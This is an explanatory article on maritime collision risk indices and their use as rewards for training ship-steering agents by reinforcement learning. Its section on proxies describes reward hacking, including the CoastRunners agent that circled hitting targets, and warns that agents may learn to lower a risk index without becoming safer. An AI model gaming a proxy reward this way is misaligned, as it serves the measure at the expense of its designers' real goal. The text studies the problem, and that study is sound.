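# Hand-built risk indices as rewards, and how learned agents exploit them

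## Encounters at sea, rewards and proxies

A collision risk index (CRI) is a formula that summarises the geometry of an encounter between ships as one number, often between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for more danger. Engineers built these indices by hand from distances, speeds and bearings, mainly to help crews judge which nearby ships needed attention. Researchers have since also used them as penalties when training programs to steer ships by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually comes to favour those that score best. If the score includes the risk index as a penalty, the program learns to lower the index. A lower index usually goes with a safer passage, but not always, and a program that tries millions of manoeuvres may well find the exceptions. Designers of self-driving cars and mobile robots face the same problem with their own danger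 scores.

### Two ships and the closest point of approach

The own ship is the ship under control, and a target ship is any ship it meets. If both hold their course and speed, they are nearest each other at the closest point of approach (CPA). DCPA is the distance between the ships at that point, and TCPA is the time left until they reach it.

Both numbers follow from positions and velocities. Let **p** be the target ship's position minus the own ship's, and let **v** be the target ship's velocity minus the own ship's. This **v** is the relative velocity, the motion of the target ship as an observer on the own ship's deck would plot it. After a time *t* the target ship lies at **p** + **v***t* from the own ship, so the squared distance is

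$$d(t)^2 = |\mathbf{p}|^2 + 2t\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}) + t^2|\mathbf{v}|^2$$

The dot product **p**·**v** is the product of the two east components plus the product of the two north components. The expression is a parabola in *t*, and it is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \text{DCPA} = |\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{v}\cdot\text{TCPA}|$$

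*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) uses the same expressions, written out in coordinates, for a simulated tanker 320 metres long. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If both ships move with the same velocity, their relative velocity **v** is zero, the distance between them never changes, and TCPA is undefined.

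In a simple crossing, the own ship steams north at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour). A target ship 4 miles to the east and 3 miles to the north steams west, also at 10 knots. Then **p** = (4, 3) and **v** = (−10, 0) − (0, 10) = (−10, −10). The dot product is −70 and |**v**|² is 200, so TCPA is 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes. At that moment the target ship is half a mile east and half a mile south of the own ship, which makes DCPA 0.71 miles. The own ship reaches the crossing point of the two tracks six minutes before the target ship, so it passes ahead of the target's bow.

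Now let the own ship turn to starboard (right) straight away, and ignore the time that the turn takes.

| Turn to starboard | TCPA (minutes) | DCPA (nautical miles) | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21.0 | 0.71 | ahead |
| 10° | 19.6 | 0.27 | ahead |
| 16.3° | 18.8 | 0 | collision |
| 37° | 16.5 | 0.89 | astern |
| 60° | 14.4 | 1.86 | astern |

A small turn in this direction, such as 10 degrees, is worse than holding course, because the own ship has to turn through the collision course before it can pass behind the target ship.

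The arithmetic is exact, but it assumes that no ship manoeuvres. Waltz and Okhrin point out that CPA measures leave out any turn already in progress and cannot on their own guarantee that ships avoid each other.

### What the collision regulations require

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, date from 1972 and bind all vessels on the high seas and on the navigable waters connected to them. The text in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* treats an approaching ship as a collision risk if its compass bearing does not appreciably change. That is the 16.3-degree row of the table, where the target ship stays in the same direction and only gets closer. The rules that matter most for steering are these:

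- Rule 8: act in ample time, change course or speed by enough for the other ship to notice readily, avoid a string of small changes, and pass at a safe distance.
- Rule 13: a ship that overtakes another keeps clear of it. Overtaking means coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the line that runs straight out from the other ship's side.
- Rule 14: two power-driven ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard, so that each passes on the other's port (left) side.
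- Rule 15: when two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on her starboard side gives way and, if circumstances allow, does not cross ahead.
- Rule 16: the give-way ship takes "early and substantial action to keep well clear".
- Rule 17: the other ship, the stand-on ship, holds her course and speed. She may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not doing so, and she must act once the give-way ship alone can no longer prevent a collision.

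In the example, the target ship is to starboard, so the own ship has to give way, and the last two rows of the table are the ones to aim for.

Rule 13 is unusual in giving a figure, 22.5 degrees. Rule 16 doesn't specify how many degrees count as "substantial", and Rule 8 doesn't specify a safe distance in metres. This is sensible for a human crew, because the right answer changes with the size of the ships, the room to manoeuvre and the visibility, and seamen are expected to use judgement under Rule 2. But a programmer has to choose a number, even for "nearly reciprocal" courses, the test for a head-on meeting. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, report that court decisions put this threshold at about 6 degrees either side of exactly opposite, whereas Waltz and Okhrin's program uses 5.

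The safety distances differ far more. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) sets the minimal safe encounter distance at 320 metres. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for training ship controllers, uses a margin of at least 50 metres, which widens when ships approach each other quickly. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) uses a warning distance of 4 metres for unmanned surface vessels. None of these figures comes from the regulations, though each may suit its own vessel and simulator.

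Larsen and colleagues found Rule 8 especially hard to quantify and concentrated on Rules 14 to 16. They used a measure of collision risk instead of coding even those rules directly. Even a perfect measure of collision risk would miss part of Rule 8's purpose. The rule calls for large alterations partly so that the other crew can tell what a ship is doing, and, as the researchers note, such a sharp turn is often not the best one for saving energy or even for lowering collision risk.

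### Learning to steer from rewards

Waltz and Okhrin's tanker illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the situation at one moment, including the positions and motions of the ships. The agent is the program that steers, and an action is what it does next. Every three seconds, it can move the rudder 5 degrees either way or leave it alone. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The reward is a number the simulator returns after every action.

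One simulated voyage is an episode, and the tanker's episodes last until it reaches its goal or 75 minutes have gone by. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Waltz and Okhrin set it to 0.999. In the crossing above, the closest point is 21 minutes away, or 420 three-second steps, so a penalty there keeps about 66 percent of its weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would keep about 1.5 percent, and the agent would have little reason to act early.

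The goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return. The tanker's agent starts with random rudder movements, and over ten million steps its network learns to estimate the return from each action. Safety affects training only through the reward, the range of situations in the simulator and the limits on the rudder.

### Why designers add a risk penalty

The simplest reward would depend only on outcomes. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control* gives 200 points for reaching the goal, −300 for a collision and −50 for running out of time. An agent trained on these three rewards alone would learn slowly. Ships scattered at random over open water often pose no threat to one another, so in many episodes the agent would learn nothing about avoiding collisions. Collisions also become rarer as the agent improves. In Larsen and colleagues' training, which did use a risk penalty, the collision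 rate fell to near zero after about 4,000 episodes. A penalty for collisions alone also treats a miss by ten metres the same as a miss by two miles. When a collision does happen, the rudder movement that caused it may have come hundreds of steps earlier.

Delayed rewards cause the same problem when the agent is rewarded for obeying the rules. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) explains that checking compliance only once, at the end of the voyage, makes it much harder to learn, and instead checks the rules repeatedly along the way.

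Designers therefore add a dense penalty, which can apply at every step of an encounter. The penalty in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control* applies to each target ship with a DCPA below 4 metres and a TCPA between 0 and 12 seconds. It equals 3 times the square of the shortfall in DCPA (as a fraction of the 4 metres), times a factor that rises from one half to 1 as TCPA falls. For a target ship on a collision course with six seconds to go, the penalty is 2.25 points per step. If the own ship steers to miss by 2 metres, the penalty drops to 0.56. The agent gets this feedback before any contact and learns from near misses as well as collisions. *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) follows the same pattern, with four dense terms and a few rewards at the end of the voyage, and gives efficient use of training data as a reason.

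*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested whether a larger collision penalty could replace a dense penalty for closeness, using an agent that had to get past pillars. The dense penalty produced a safety margin in every training run. Without it, collision penalties 25 and 50 times the original, with ten runs each, widened the margin only partially and unreliably. The experiment covered two penalty sizes and no ships, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it supports the designers' habit of using a dense risk term. Designers can also make danger more common in training. Waltz and Okhrin place most of their target ships so that the tanker has to steer, and they let an episode continue after a collision to collect more strongly negative examples. They also use a dense risk penalty.

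DeepMind (2020) warns that rewards given along the way can change which policy is best, unless they have a mathematical form that rules this out. *JaxNaviSim* uses that form for progress towards the goal, but acknowledges that its penalties for clearance, collisions and leaving the area do change the objective. An agent under a dense risk penalty weighs arriving against the total penalty it accumulates, and the behaviour that keeps that total small may not be the safest.

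### Proxies and reward hacking

The designer of a ship controller wants the ship to complete its voyage safely. Nobody can measure this true objective every three seconds, so the reward relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Larsen and colleagues reason that the COLREGs exist to reduce collision risk, so the rules and the level of risk are correlated, and a risk measure may serve as what they call a proxy for the rules. The risk index then stands in for both collision danger and the COLREGs.

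Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as gaming the formal objective with solutions that are literally valid but miss the designer's intent. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the course, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Unlike an agent that has not yet learned to steer, which gets a low return and may improve with practice, an agent that hacks its reward gets a high return, so more practice may only reinforce the behavior.

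Amodei and colleagues trace some of these cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A proxy can track the true objective closely under ordinary conditions but not under strong optimisation. A risk index may well track danger among ships that human crews steer, since no crew picks its manoeuvres to suit the index. But the argument from correlation may not hold for manoeuvres that a program picks because they score well.

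Proxies often work. Larsen and colleagues' agent, for example, behaved correctly in all 100 episodes of each of three two-ship tests. But an officer who sees a high number on a risk display wants to know which ship is causing it, and gains nothing from the number itself. How does an agent behave when it is rewarded for lowering that number?

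## How maritime risk models score an encounter

Designers of risk indices have never agreed on what should go into them. Huang and van Gelder (2020), in *Collision risk measure for triggering evasive actions of maritime autonomous surface ships*, list six kinds of formula for a collision risk index, plus a group of lookup tables, and they count ship domains and several other methods separately. Most of these formulas don't show an officer when she has to act, because they leave out what her own ship can still do.

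*Critical Collision Risk Index Based on the Field Theory* (Ma, Wang and Wang, 2022) gives a test case that makes the formulas easy to compare. Six target ships surround an own ship steaming north at 17 knots (the speed follows from the relative motions the paper lists).

| Target ship | Bearing | Distance (miles) | Course | Speed (knots) | Relative speed (knots) | DCPA (miles) | TCPA (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
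| T1 | 030° | 6 | 240° | 17 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| T2 | 067° | 11 | 285.5° | 8 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 30.4 |
| T3 | 090° | 8 | 328° | 20 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| T4 | 175° | 5 | 000° | 20 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 99.6 |
| T5 | 260° | 7 | 030.5° | 22 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| T6 | 315° | 10 | 080° | 17 | 21.9 | 0.9 | 27.3 |

T1, T3 and T5 are on collision courses. T6 crosses ahead from the port side and misses by 0.9 miles. T4 approaches slowly from astern and passes to starboard after an hour and forty minutes, and T2 never comes within 7 miles. Any officer would deal with T1 first. The other five are harder to rank, and their order depends on the formula.

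### Kearon's weighted sum

J. Kearon presented the earliest collision risk index at a London conference in 1977. Xu, Geng and Wen (2016), in *Modeling of Ship Collision Risk Index Based on Complex Plane*, give it as

$$\lambda = (a\cdot\text{DCPA})^2 + (b\cdot\text{TCPA})^2$$

with DCPA in nautical miles and TCPA in minutes. The weight *a* is always 5. The weight *b* is 0.5 for a ship that comes from starboard and 1 for a ship that comes from port. A smaller λ means more danger, so the lower *b* makes ships to starboard look more dangerous, which fits the own ship's duty to give way to them. The index needs only what a radar plot already supplies.

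T1 comes from starboard and scores (5 × 0)² + (0.5 × 12.2)² = 37, the lowest and therefore most dangerous score of the six. T6 comes from port and scores (5 × 0.9)² + 27.3² = 766. T5, also from port, scores 37.1² = 1,376. Kearon's index ranks T6 as more dangerous than T5, even though T6 will miss by 0.9 miles and T5 is on a collision course, because T6 reaches its closest point about ten minutes sooner. T2 stays 7 miles away but scores 1,456, so the index rates it only slightly safer than T5.

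Xu and colleagues give a starker example using the port weights. A ship on a collision course 11 minutes away scores 121, while a ship that will pass 2 miles off in one minute scores 101. A lower score means more danger, so the formula ranks the passing ship as the greater risk. They object that the formula adds miles to minutes, and that its weights depend only on the side the ship comes from. With *b* = 1, a mile of clearance counts as much as five minutes in every encounter, whether the ships are tankers or tugs.

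*A Survey on Ship Collision Risk Evaluation* (Xu and Wang, 2014) gives the same formula but interprets a larger λ as more dangerous. This is probably a mistake, because λ increases with both distance and time, so the most distant ship would be rated the greatest threat.

Repairs to the formula brought faults of their own. Xu and colleagues propose an index in which a larger value means more danger. For a ship with a DCPA of 0.1 miles and a TCPA of 11 minutes it gives 20, and for one with 2.1 miles and 1 minute it gives 0.95. This order is right, but both values are simply their safe distance of 2 miles divided by the DCPA. Time has dropped out. They also criticise an index by Liu and Hu, which multiplies two shortfalls:

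$$\rho = \frac{R_0 - \text{DCPA}}{R_0}\cdot\frac{T_0 - \text{TCPA}}{T_0}$$

Here *R*₀ is the radius of a safe area and *T*₀ marks the last chance to steer clear. If a ship is beyond both limits, both factors are negative, so their product is positive. With limits of 2 miles and 15 minutes, T2 would score 2.57 and T1 only 0.19. A programmer would have to add a rule that sets the score to zero outside the limits.

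### Fuzzy indices

A fuzzy index combines measurements in different units, such as miles and minutes, by converting each one into a grade between 0 and 1 with a curve called a membership function. A grade of 1 for DCPA means that the passing distance is fully dangerous, and 0 means that it isn't dangerous at all. The designer then multiplies each grade by a weight and adds the results. This approach assumes that experienced seamen can supply sensible thresholds and weights, and that a low grade on one measurement can offset a high grade on another.

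Xu and Wang describe several versions. Yan's, from 2002, uses a smooth curve for distance and time:

$$r(x) = 2^{-(x/x_0)^2}$$

The grade is 1 at zero and falls to one half at the threshold *x*₀. Yan gives DCPA a weight of 0.4 and TCPA a weight of 0.2. The distance between the ships, the target ship's relative position, the ratio of speeds and the angle between the courses get 0.1 each.

A simplified score uses only DCPA and TCPA, weighted two to one as in Yan, with thresholds of 2 miles and 15 minutes. T1 has a distance grade of 1 and a time grade of 0.632, so its score is (2 × 1 + 0.632)/3 = 0.88. T4 has a distance grade of 0.973 and a time grade of almost zero, but still scores 0.65. T6 scores 0.61. T4 will take an hour and forty minutes to draw level, yet it scores higher than T6, which will cross the bow in 27 minutes, because T4 will pass half a mile closer.

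Multiplying the grades instead of adding them cures this. Yang, Wang and Liu (2023), in *A Novel Ship Domain-oriented Parameter of Ship Collision Risk*, favour the product used by Mou and colleagues in 2010:

$$R = R_{\text{basic}}\cdot F_{\text{angle}}\cdot e^{-\text{TCPA}/10}\cdot e^{-\text{DCPA}}$$

*R*basic is a background risk for the waterway, and *F*angle depends on the type of encounter. The two exponentials alone give 0.00003 for T4, 0.024 for T5 and 0.027 for T6, so the near miss again scores slightly higher than the collision course.

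The weights vary widely between designers. Yang and colleagues report that Nguyen and co-workers gave TCPA five times the weight of DCPA, while Zhao and co-workers gave DCPA slightly more weight than TCPA (0.45 against 0.36). Zheng's index, as described in Xu and Wang's survey, gives both a weight of 0.38. In the two-grade example, giving TCPA five times the weight of DCPA moves T6 from fifth place to second in the ranking, with a score of 0.23 against 0.18 for T5.

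The warning levels vary too. A score of 0.68 calls for immediate action on Nguyen's scale, where the top level starts at 0.667, but it is moderate on Zhou and Wu's, where the high level starts at 0.7. On Zhao's five-step scale it is high but not extremely high. Each scale was made for its own formula, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a reader who sees "collision risk 0.68" in a paper learns very little.

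### Ship domains

A ship domain replaces the single safe distance with an area, which can be larger on one side than on another. Fujii introduced the idea in 1971 after studying traffic in Japan. His domain is an ellipse centred on the ship, 8 ship lengths long and 3.2 wide in overtaking, and smaller in harbours and narrow channels. (Xu and Wang call these figures semi-axes. But Huang and van Gelder describe a circle with a radius of 4.25 ship lengths as slightly larger than Fujii's ellipse, which only works if 8 lengths is the full axis.)

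Goodwin's 1975 domain is based on traffic records and simulator exercises for the southern North Sea. Its three sectors reach 0.85 miles to starboard, 0.7 to port and 0.45 astern. The starboard side is larger because of the collision regulations. According to Xu and Wang, Goodwin's domain is the area navigators would like to have, while Fujii's is what they accept in practice. For a ship 185 metres long, Fujii's ellipse reaches only 0.16 miles to each side.

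Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska (2021), in *A ship domain-based model of collision risk for near-miss detection*, turn the area into a number. They shrink or enlarge the domain until the target ship's predicted track just touches its edge, and call the scale factor *f*min. The degree of domain violation is then

$$\text{DDV} = \max(1 - f_{\min},\,0)$$

The violation is 1 for a track through the ship's own position and 0 for a track that stays outside the domain. T4 passes 0.4 miles to starboard, where the limit of Goodwin's domain is 0.85 miles, so *f*min is 0.4/0.85 = 0.47 and the violation is 0.53. T6 comes closest on the starboard bow, at 0.9 miles, and scores 0. With Fujii's ellipse around a 185-metre ship, T4 would also score 0.

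The measure does not include time, so T1, T3 and T5 all score 1 although they are 12, 45 and 37 minutes away. Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska therefore also calculate the time until the target ship enters the domain. With Goodwin's distances, this is about 10.5 minutes for T1, 40 for T3 and 33 for T5.

Their full index adds four variables to the degree of domain violation. The first is relative speed as a fraction of 30 knots. The second is the angle between the courses, which counts 0 for parallel courses and 1 for perpendicular ones. The third compares the target ship's current distance with the distance at which the own ship has to act, and the fourth measures how much nearby third ships restrict either vessel. Two serving officers, one retired officer and the designers agreed on 65 rules for combining the five variables into a level of risk. If the degree of domain violation is zero, the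 index returns "safe" regardless of the other four variables.

### The vessel conflict ranking operator

Zhang and colleagues designed the vessel conflict ranking operator in 2015 to search recorded traffic for near misses. Their raw material was AIS data, the position, course and speed that ships broadcast automatically. They wanted to avoid DCPA and TCPA, which they thought could misclassify some head-on meetings. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Application of simulated AIS data to study the collision risk system*, give the formula with its fitted coefficients:

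$$\text{VCRO} = 3.87\,\frac{y}{x}\,(\sin z + 0.386\sin 2z)$$

In the operator, *x* is the distance between the ships, *y* is their relative speed, and *z* is an angle that depends on their headings. It is based on the assumption that danger rises in proportion to relative speed and falls in proportion to distance. Its form was guided by expert judgement, and its coefficients come from a least-squares fit to traffic data.

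If *z* is the difference between the headings, T6 has *y*/*x* = 2.19 and *z* = 80°, so it scores 3.87 × 2.19 × 1.117 = 9.5, almost as much as T1's 10.1. T2 scores 6.8, more than T3 or T5, even though T2 will pass 7 miles away and the other two are on collision courses. The formula doesn't include the passing distance. Zhang and colleagues meant it for ships that are already close, where the passing distance has less room to vary, but T2 is 11 miles off.

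Lee and colleagues found a worse problem when they simulated a head-on meeting. When the courses were exactly opposite, both sines were zero, so the score fell to zero while the ships were still approaching each other. They dropped the angle term whenever the headings were within 5 degrees of parallel or opposite. This also raised the score for T4, which was on the same course as the own ship, from 0 to 2.3.

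### Counting the manoeuvres that remain

All of these scores describe the approach of the target ship. Huang and van Gelder ask what the own ship can still do about it. Their time-varying collision risk is a ratio:

$$\text{TCR}(t) = \frac{\text{reachable manoeuvres that lead to a collision}}{\text{all reachable manoeuvres}}$$

A program first works out which changes of course and speed the ship can achieve, given its mass, maximum forces and steering controller. It then marks every change that would bring a target ship inside a safety circle, assuming the target ships hold course and speed. The set of velocities that lead to a collision is called a velocity obstacle. Finally, the program calculates the share of achievable changes that are marked. A value of 1 means that no manoeuvre available to that ship and controller will keep the circle clear.

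The test of the measure used a simulated ship 88 metres long, travelling at 10 knots, with a circle of 0.2 miles. A target ship was placed at every position from 0.5 to 2.9 miles away, with its velocity adjusted each time to keep DCPA at 0.15 miles and TCPA at 0.15 hours. An index built from those two numbers alone would give the same score everywhere, but the share of blocked manoeuvres varied widely and was highest for ships directly to port or starboard. The share still varied when the distance was fixed at 2.5 miles.

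Manoeuvrability also had a large effect on risk. In a crossing on a collision course, the standard ship could turn by up to 57 degrees and had a risk of 0.48. With 30 percent more force available, it could turn by up to 74 degrees and the risk fell to 0.37. With 30 percent less, it could turn by only 40 degrees and the risk rose to 0.66. For a ship that could change velocity instantly, the risk was 0.16. A model that ignores the ship's limits would therefore put the risk of this encounter at about a third of the standard ship's value.

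The ratio gives every reachable manoeuvre the same weight, including turns that the collision regulations discourage, though Huang and van Gelder suggest that a program could remove those. It also depends on the assumed controller, so a crew with a different controller might still escape when the ratio is 1.

The ratio's main strength is that it can assess several ships together. In Huang and van Gelder's *Measuring Ship Collision Risk in a Dense Traffic Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the measure gave 0.749 for one target ship and 0.925 after a second joined with the same DCPA and TCPA. Huang and van Gelder also arranged three target ships in three patterns, keeping each ship's DCPA, TCPA and distance the same. The risk was 0.61 with the ships in line, 0.62 with them slightly scattered and 0.93 with them approaching from all sides. Ships in line block much the same manoeuvres,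 so a manoeuvre that avoids the nearest ship also avoids the others.

We can do a simplified count for the six ships by hand if we assume that the own ship keeps its speed of 17 knots and can instantly turn up to 60 degrees either way. A course counts as blocked if it would bring the own ship within a mile of another ship.

| Target ship | Blocked courses (degrees from present course) | Share of the 120 degrees |
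|---|---|---|
| T1 | 19 port to 19 starboard | 32% |
| T2 | 43 to 57 starboard | 12% |
| T3 | 17 port to 31 starboard | 40% |
| T4 | 1 port to 3 starboard | 3% |
| T5 | 50 port to 13 starboard | 52% |
| T6 | 1 port to 21 starboard | 19% |

Together the six ships block 80 percent of the courses. A starboard turn of about 37 degrees would clear all of them by more than a mile. T2 gets a low risk score in most indices because it will pass 7 miles away, but it blocks the courses from 43 to 57 degrees, so an officer who turned a little further for extra safety would steer straight for it.

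No simple way of combining six separate scores gives the 80 percent. The largest score is 52 percent, the sum is 159 percent and the average is 27 percent. Huang and van Gelder describe the general problem. The maximum ignores lesser threats, a sum can make many harmless ships look like one emergency, and an average can fall when another ship arrives.

### Where the rankings differ

The next table lists the scores, with ranks in brackets. The risk field is Ma and colleagues' own index. For the three ships on collision courses, it is very close to (relative speed / distance)², which for T1 is (29.4/6)² = 24.0.

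| Target ship | Kearon (low is dangerous) | Fuzzy sum | Domain violation | Conflict operator | Risk field | Courses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 37 (1) | 0.877 (1) | 1 (1=) | 10.1 (1) | 24.0 (1) | 32% (3) |
| T2 | 1,456 (5) | 0.019 (6) | 0 (5=) | 6.8 (3) | 0.42 (5) | 12% (5) |
| T3 | 513 (2) | 0.667 (3) | 1 (1=) | 4.5 (5) | 1.7 (4) | 40% (2) |
| T4 | 2,484 (6) | 0.648 (4) | 0.53 (4) | 0 (6) | 0.41 (6) | 3% (6) |
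| T5 | 1,376 (4) | 0.671 (2) | 1 (1=) | 5.3 (4) | 2.6 (3) | 52% (1) |
| T6 | 766 (3) | 0.613 (5) | 0 (5=) | 9.5 (2) | 4.0 (2) | 19% (4) |

Five of the six measures rank T1 first, alone or in a tie. The count of blocked courses ranks T5 and T3 above T1 because it ignores how soon a collision would happen. The other rankings vary widely, with T6 anywhere from second to joint last and T5 anywhere from first to fourth. Kearon's index, the conflict operator and the risk field all rank T6, a near miss, above T5, which is on a collision course, because T6 arrives sooner or closes faster. An officer might defend that order because a small change of course by T6 could turn the miss into a collision, but none of the three formulas accounts for that possibility.

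The measures can also differ in how soon they drop as an encounter ends. Xu and Wang ran three fuzzy indices through one simulated crossing, with the own ship at 15 knots and the target ship at 25. When neither ship acted, they collided and all three indices climbed towards 1. When one ship turned by 11 degrees, the ships came no closer than 1,105 metres. Zheng's and Liu's indices peaked and then dropped quickly, although the ships were still close together. Wu and Zheng's index stayed at its maximum until the ships had drawn apart. Xu and Wang attribute the difference to that index's reliance on distance, which they think is closer to how a navigator feels in that situation.

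### Tests against experts, traffic and accidents

Such disagreements would matter less if someone had shown which index best predicts collisions. This is hard to show because collisions are rare. Xu and Wang cite figures for American waters from 1969 to 1978, when between 1 and 1.7 ships were in a collision for every 10,000 voyages. A researcher would need an enormous amount of traffic data to see whether high scores come before collisions more often than before safe passages.

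Many designers have turned to experts instead. Officers supplied the rules for Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska's index and shaped the conflict ranking operator. Zhang and colleagues used the operator to screen traffic in the northern Baltic, but left the final judgment on each near miss to navigational experts. Agreement with experts is useful in a warning system for officers, but it is weaker evidence that an index predicts collisions, particularly if experts also helped build the index.

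Models are often compared on only a few encounters. Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska tested their index on three encounters from the published tests of RICAS, an alert system by Goerlandt and colleagues that uses 16 variables and 194 rules. In one, a ship at 18 knots comes up a mile behind another at 12 knots, almost exactly in its wake. The index predicted a domain violation of about 0.8 and raised an alarm. After the faster ship turned by 22.6 degrees, the predicted violation fell to zero. Adding two ships ahead raised the risk before the turn from medium-large to large, which is still an alarm. The index behaved sensibly in these three textbook situations, but they can't show how often it would miss a real danger or raise a false alarm.

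Huang and van Gelder's experiments show convincingly that encounters with equal DCPA, TCPA and distance can leave a ship with very different room to escape. But the experiments use the share of blocked manoeuvres as the standard for judging the older indices, which depart from it. The simulations can't show whether ships with a high share collide more often, because the target ships never react.

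The closest thing to a test against accidents is Yoo's 2018 study of the South Sea of Korea, which Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska summarise. Yoo searched a year of AIS data for encounters with a DCPA under 0.1 miles, a TCPA under 3 minutes and a distance under 0.3 miles. Areas with many such near misses also tended to have many reported collisions. This is encouraging, but busy areas will have more of both, so the correlation doesn't show that the thresholds pick out the dangerous encounters within an area.

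Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska, however, cite a study that found reasons to doubt the link between domain intrusions and the probability of collision for certain ships and waters. Yang and colleagues add that few researchers have tested the link. They also give a general formula from Goerlandt and colleagues (2014), in which the number of collisions in an area equals the number of encounters times the probability that an encounter becomes a collision. A ship domain can define what counts as an encounter, but the probability that it becomes a collision depends on how crews respond, which a formula made of distances and speeds does not include.

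In the newest survey, *A Comprehensive Review of Ship Collision Risk Assessment and Safety Index Development*, Firdaus, Zaman and Gurning (2026) conclude that safety indices still differ so much in their indicators and methods that results from different waterways are hard to compare. They also find that researchers often develop risk models and collision avoidance methods separately.

### What each family leaves out

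The formulas show more clearly what each family can't measure. In the table, "fuzzy indices" means the common versions, which use DCPA, TCPA and a few other measurements. "Domain violation" means that measure alone, without the four variables that Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska add.

| Family | Future turns | Third ships | Manoeuvrability | Closing speed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearon's sum | left out | left out | left out | only through TCPA | left out |
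| Fuzzy indices | left out | left out | usually left out; sometimes in a threshold | through TCPA, sometimes a speed ratio | left out |
| Domain violation | left out | left out | left out | left out | left out |
| Conflict ranking operator | left out | left out | left out | relative speed included | left out |
| Remaining manoeuvres | own ship's options included, target ships' left out | included | included in the 2020 version | through the geometry | left out |

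Every family of models assumes that the target ship will keep its present course and speed. This assumption is reasonable on the open sea, but poor near a bend in a channel or when the target ship is about to give way.

The conflict ranking operator uses relative speed, which differs from closing speed, the rate at which the distance between two ships shrinks. At the closest point of approach, the ships may still be moving fast relative to each other, but their closing speed is zero.

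None of the nine indices that Yang and colleagues tabulate considers the type of ship, so a loaded oil tanker and an empty barge of the same size, on the same track, would get the same score. This last column may be the most surprising, since risk in engineering normally combines the probability of an accident with its consequences. Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska note that papers on collision avoidance often use "risk" to mean possibility or probability alone.

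Some designers have filled individual gaps. Zhang and colleagues later extended their operator with a ship domain and a minimum distance for avoiding collision, and the full index by Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska includes relative speed and third ships. Many indices still omit weather, partly because AIS data rarely contain it in a usable form.

### Why an alarm can tolerate the gaps

An officer uses the index to decide where to look first, then consults the radar, the view from the bridge and the regulations before deciding how to steer. If the index wrongly ranks T6 above T5, she checks T6, sees that it will pass ahead, and then checks T5. She has lost about a minute and still has more than half an hour left to act.

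She also knows much of what the formula leaves out. She knows how quickly her own ship turns, can see that a third ship blocks the way to starboard, and may recognise the other vessel as a ferry that always alters course at the next buoy. The assumption that every ship holds its course does little harm either, because the system recalculates the score every time the ships move and so soon accounts for any turn by a target ship.

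For this purpose, a useful index mainly has to give high scores to the ships that need attention and not to others. Too many alerts are themselves a danger. Huang and van Gelder report that plain DCPA alarms sound so often in dense waters that officers usually switch them off, and they describe the combined indices as an attempt to reduce these false alarms. International guidance on ships' alert systems separates alarms, which need immediate action, from warnings and cautions, so even a rough score is useful if it falls in the right category.

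An officer's judgement cannot make up for a risk score that stays low until no manoeuvre will work. Huang and van Gelder argue that an index that does not measure the remaining manoeuvres will eventually fail in this way. Accident investigators often find that crews responded late or not at all.

The gaps matter more when the score controls the ship. Lee and colleagues propose a system that steers and slows the ship automatically when the conflict score enters a red zone, and returns control to the crew when the score drops back to yellow. With the original formula, the sudden zero in a head-on meeting could have ended the automatic manoeuvre while the ships were still approaching each other. An officer who saw the same zero on a display could easily have caught the error by looking out of the window.

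## Two risk indices that were used as rewards

In 2021 and 2022, two research groups trained simulated ships with a collision risk index in the reward. Larsen and colleagues trained a supply ship, and Waltz and Okhrin trained a tanker. No officer checked the index before the agent acted on it. Both agents avoided collisions in their designers' main tests, but only after the designers had adjusted the formulas a lot. The designers judged these adjustments mainly by how the agent then steered, rather than by whether the index estimated danger better. More recent rewards take other forms.

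### A four-part index for a supply ship

Larsen and colleagues simulated CyberShip II, a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship, on a calm sea. The agent controls the forward thrust and the turning force, and has to follow a path among round islands and target ships that hold their course and speed. For every target ship within the 1,500-metre range of its sensors, the simulator calculates

$$\text{CRI} = \max\left(0,\; 0.3\sqrt{u_{\text{DCPA}}\cdot u_{\text{TCPA}}} + 0.2\,u_{\theta} + 0.3\,u_R + 0.2\,u_V\right)$$

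Each *u* is a grade from a membership function, as in the older fuzzy indices. All but the last use the same kind of curve. The grade is 1 up to a lower limit *a*, 0 beyond an upper limit *b*, and in between

$$u(x) = \left(\frac{b-x}{b-a}\right)^2$$

| Part | Weight | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
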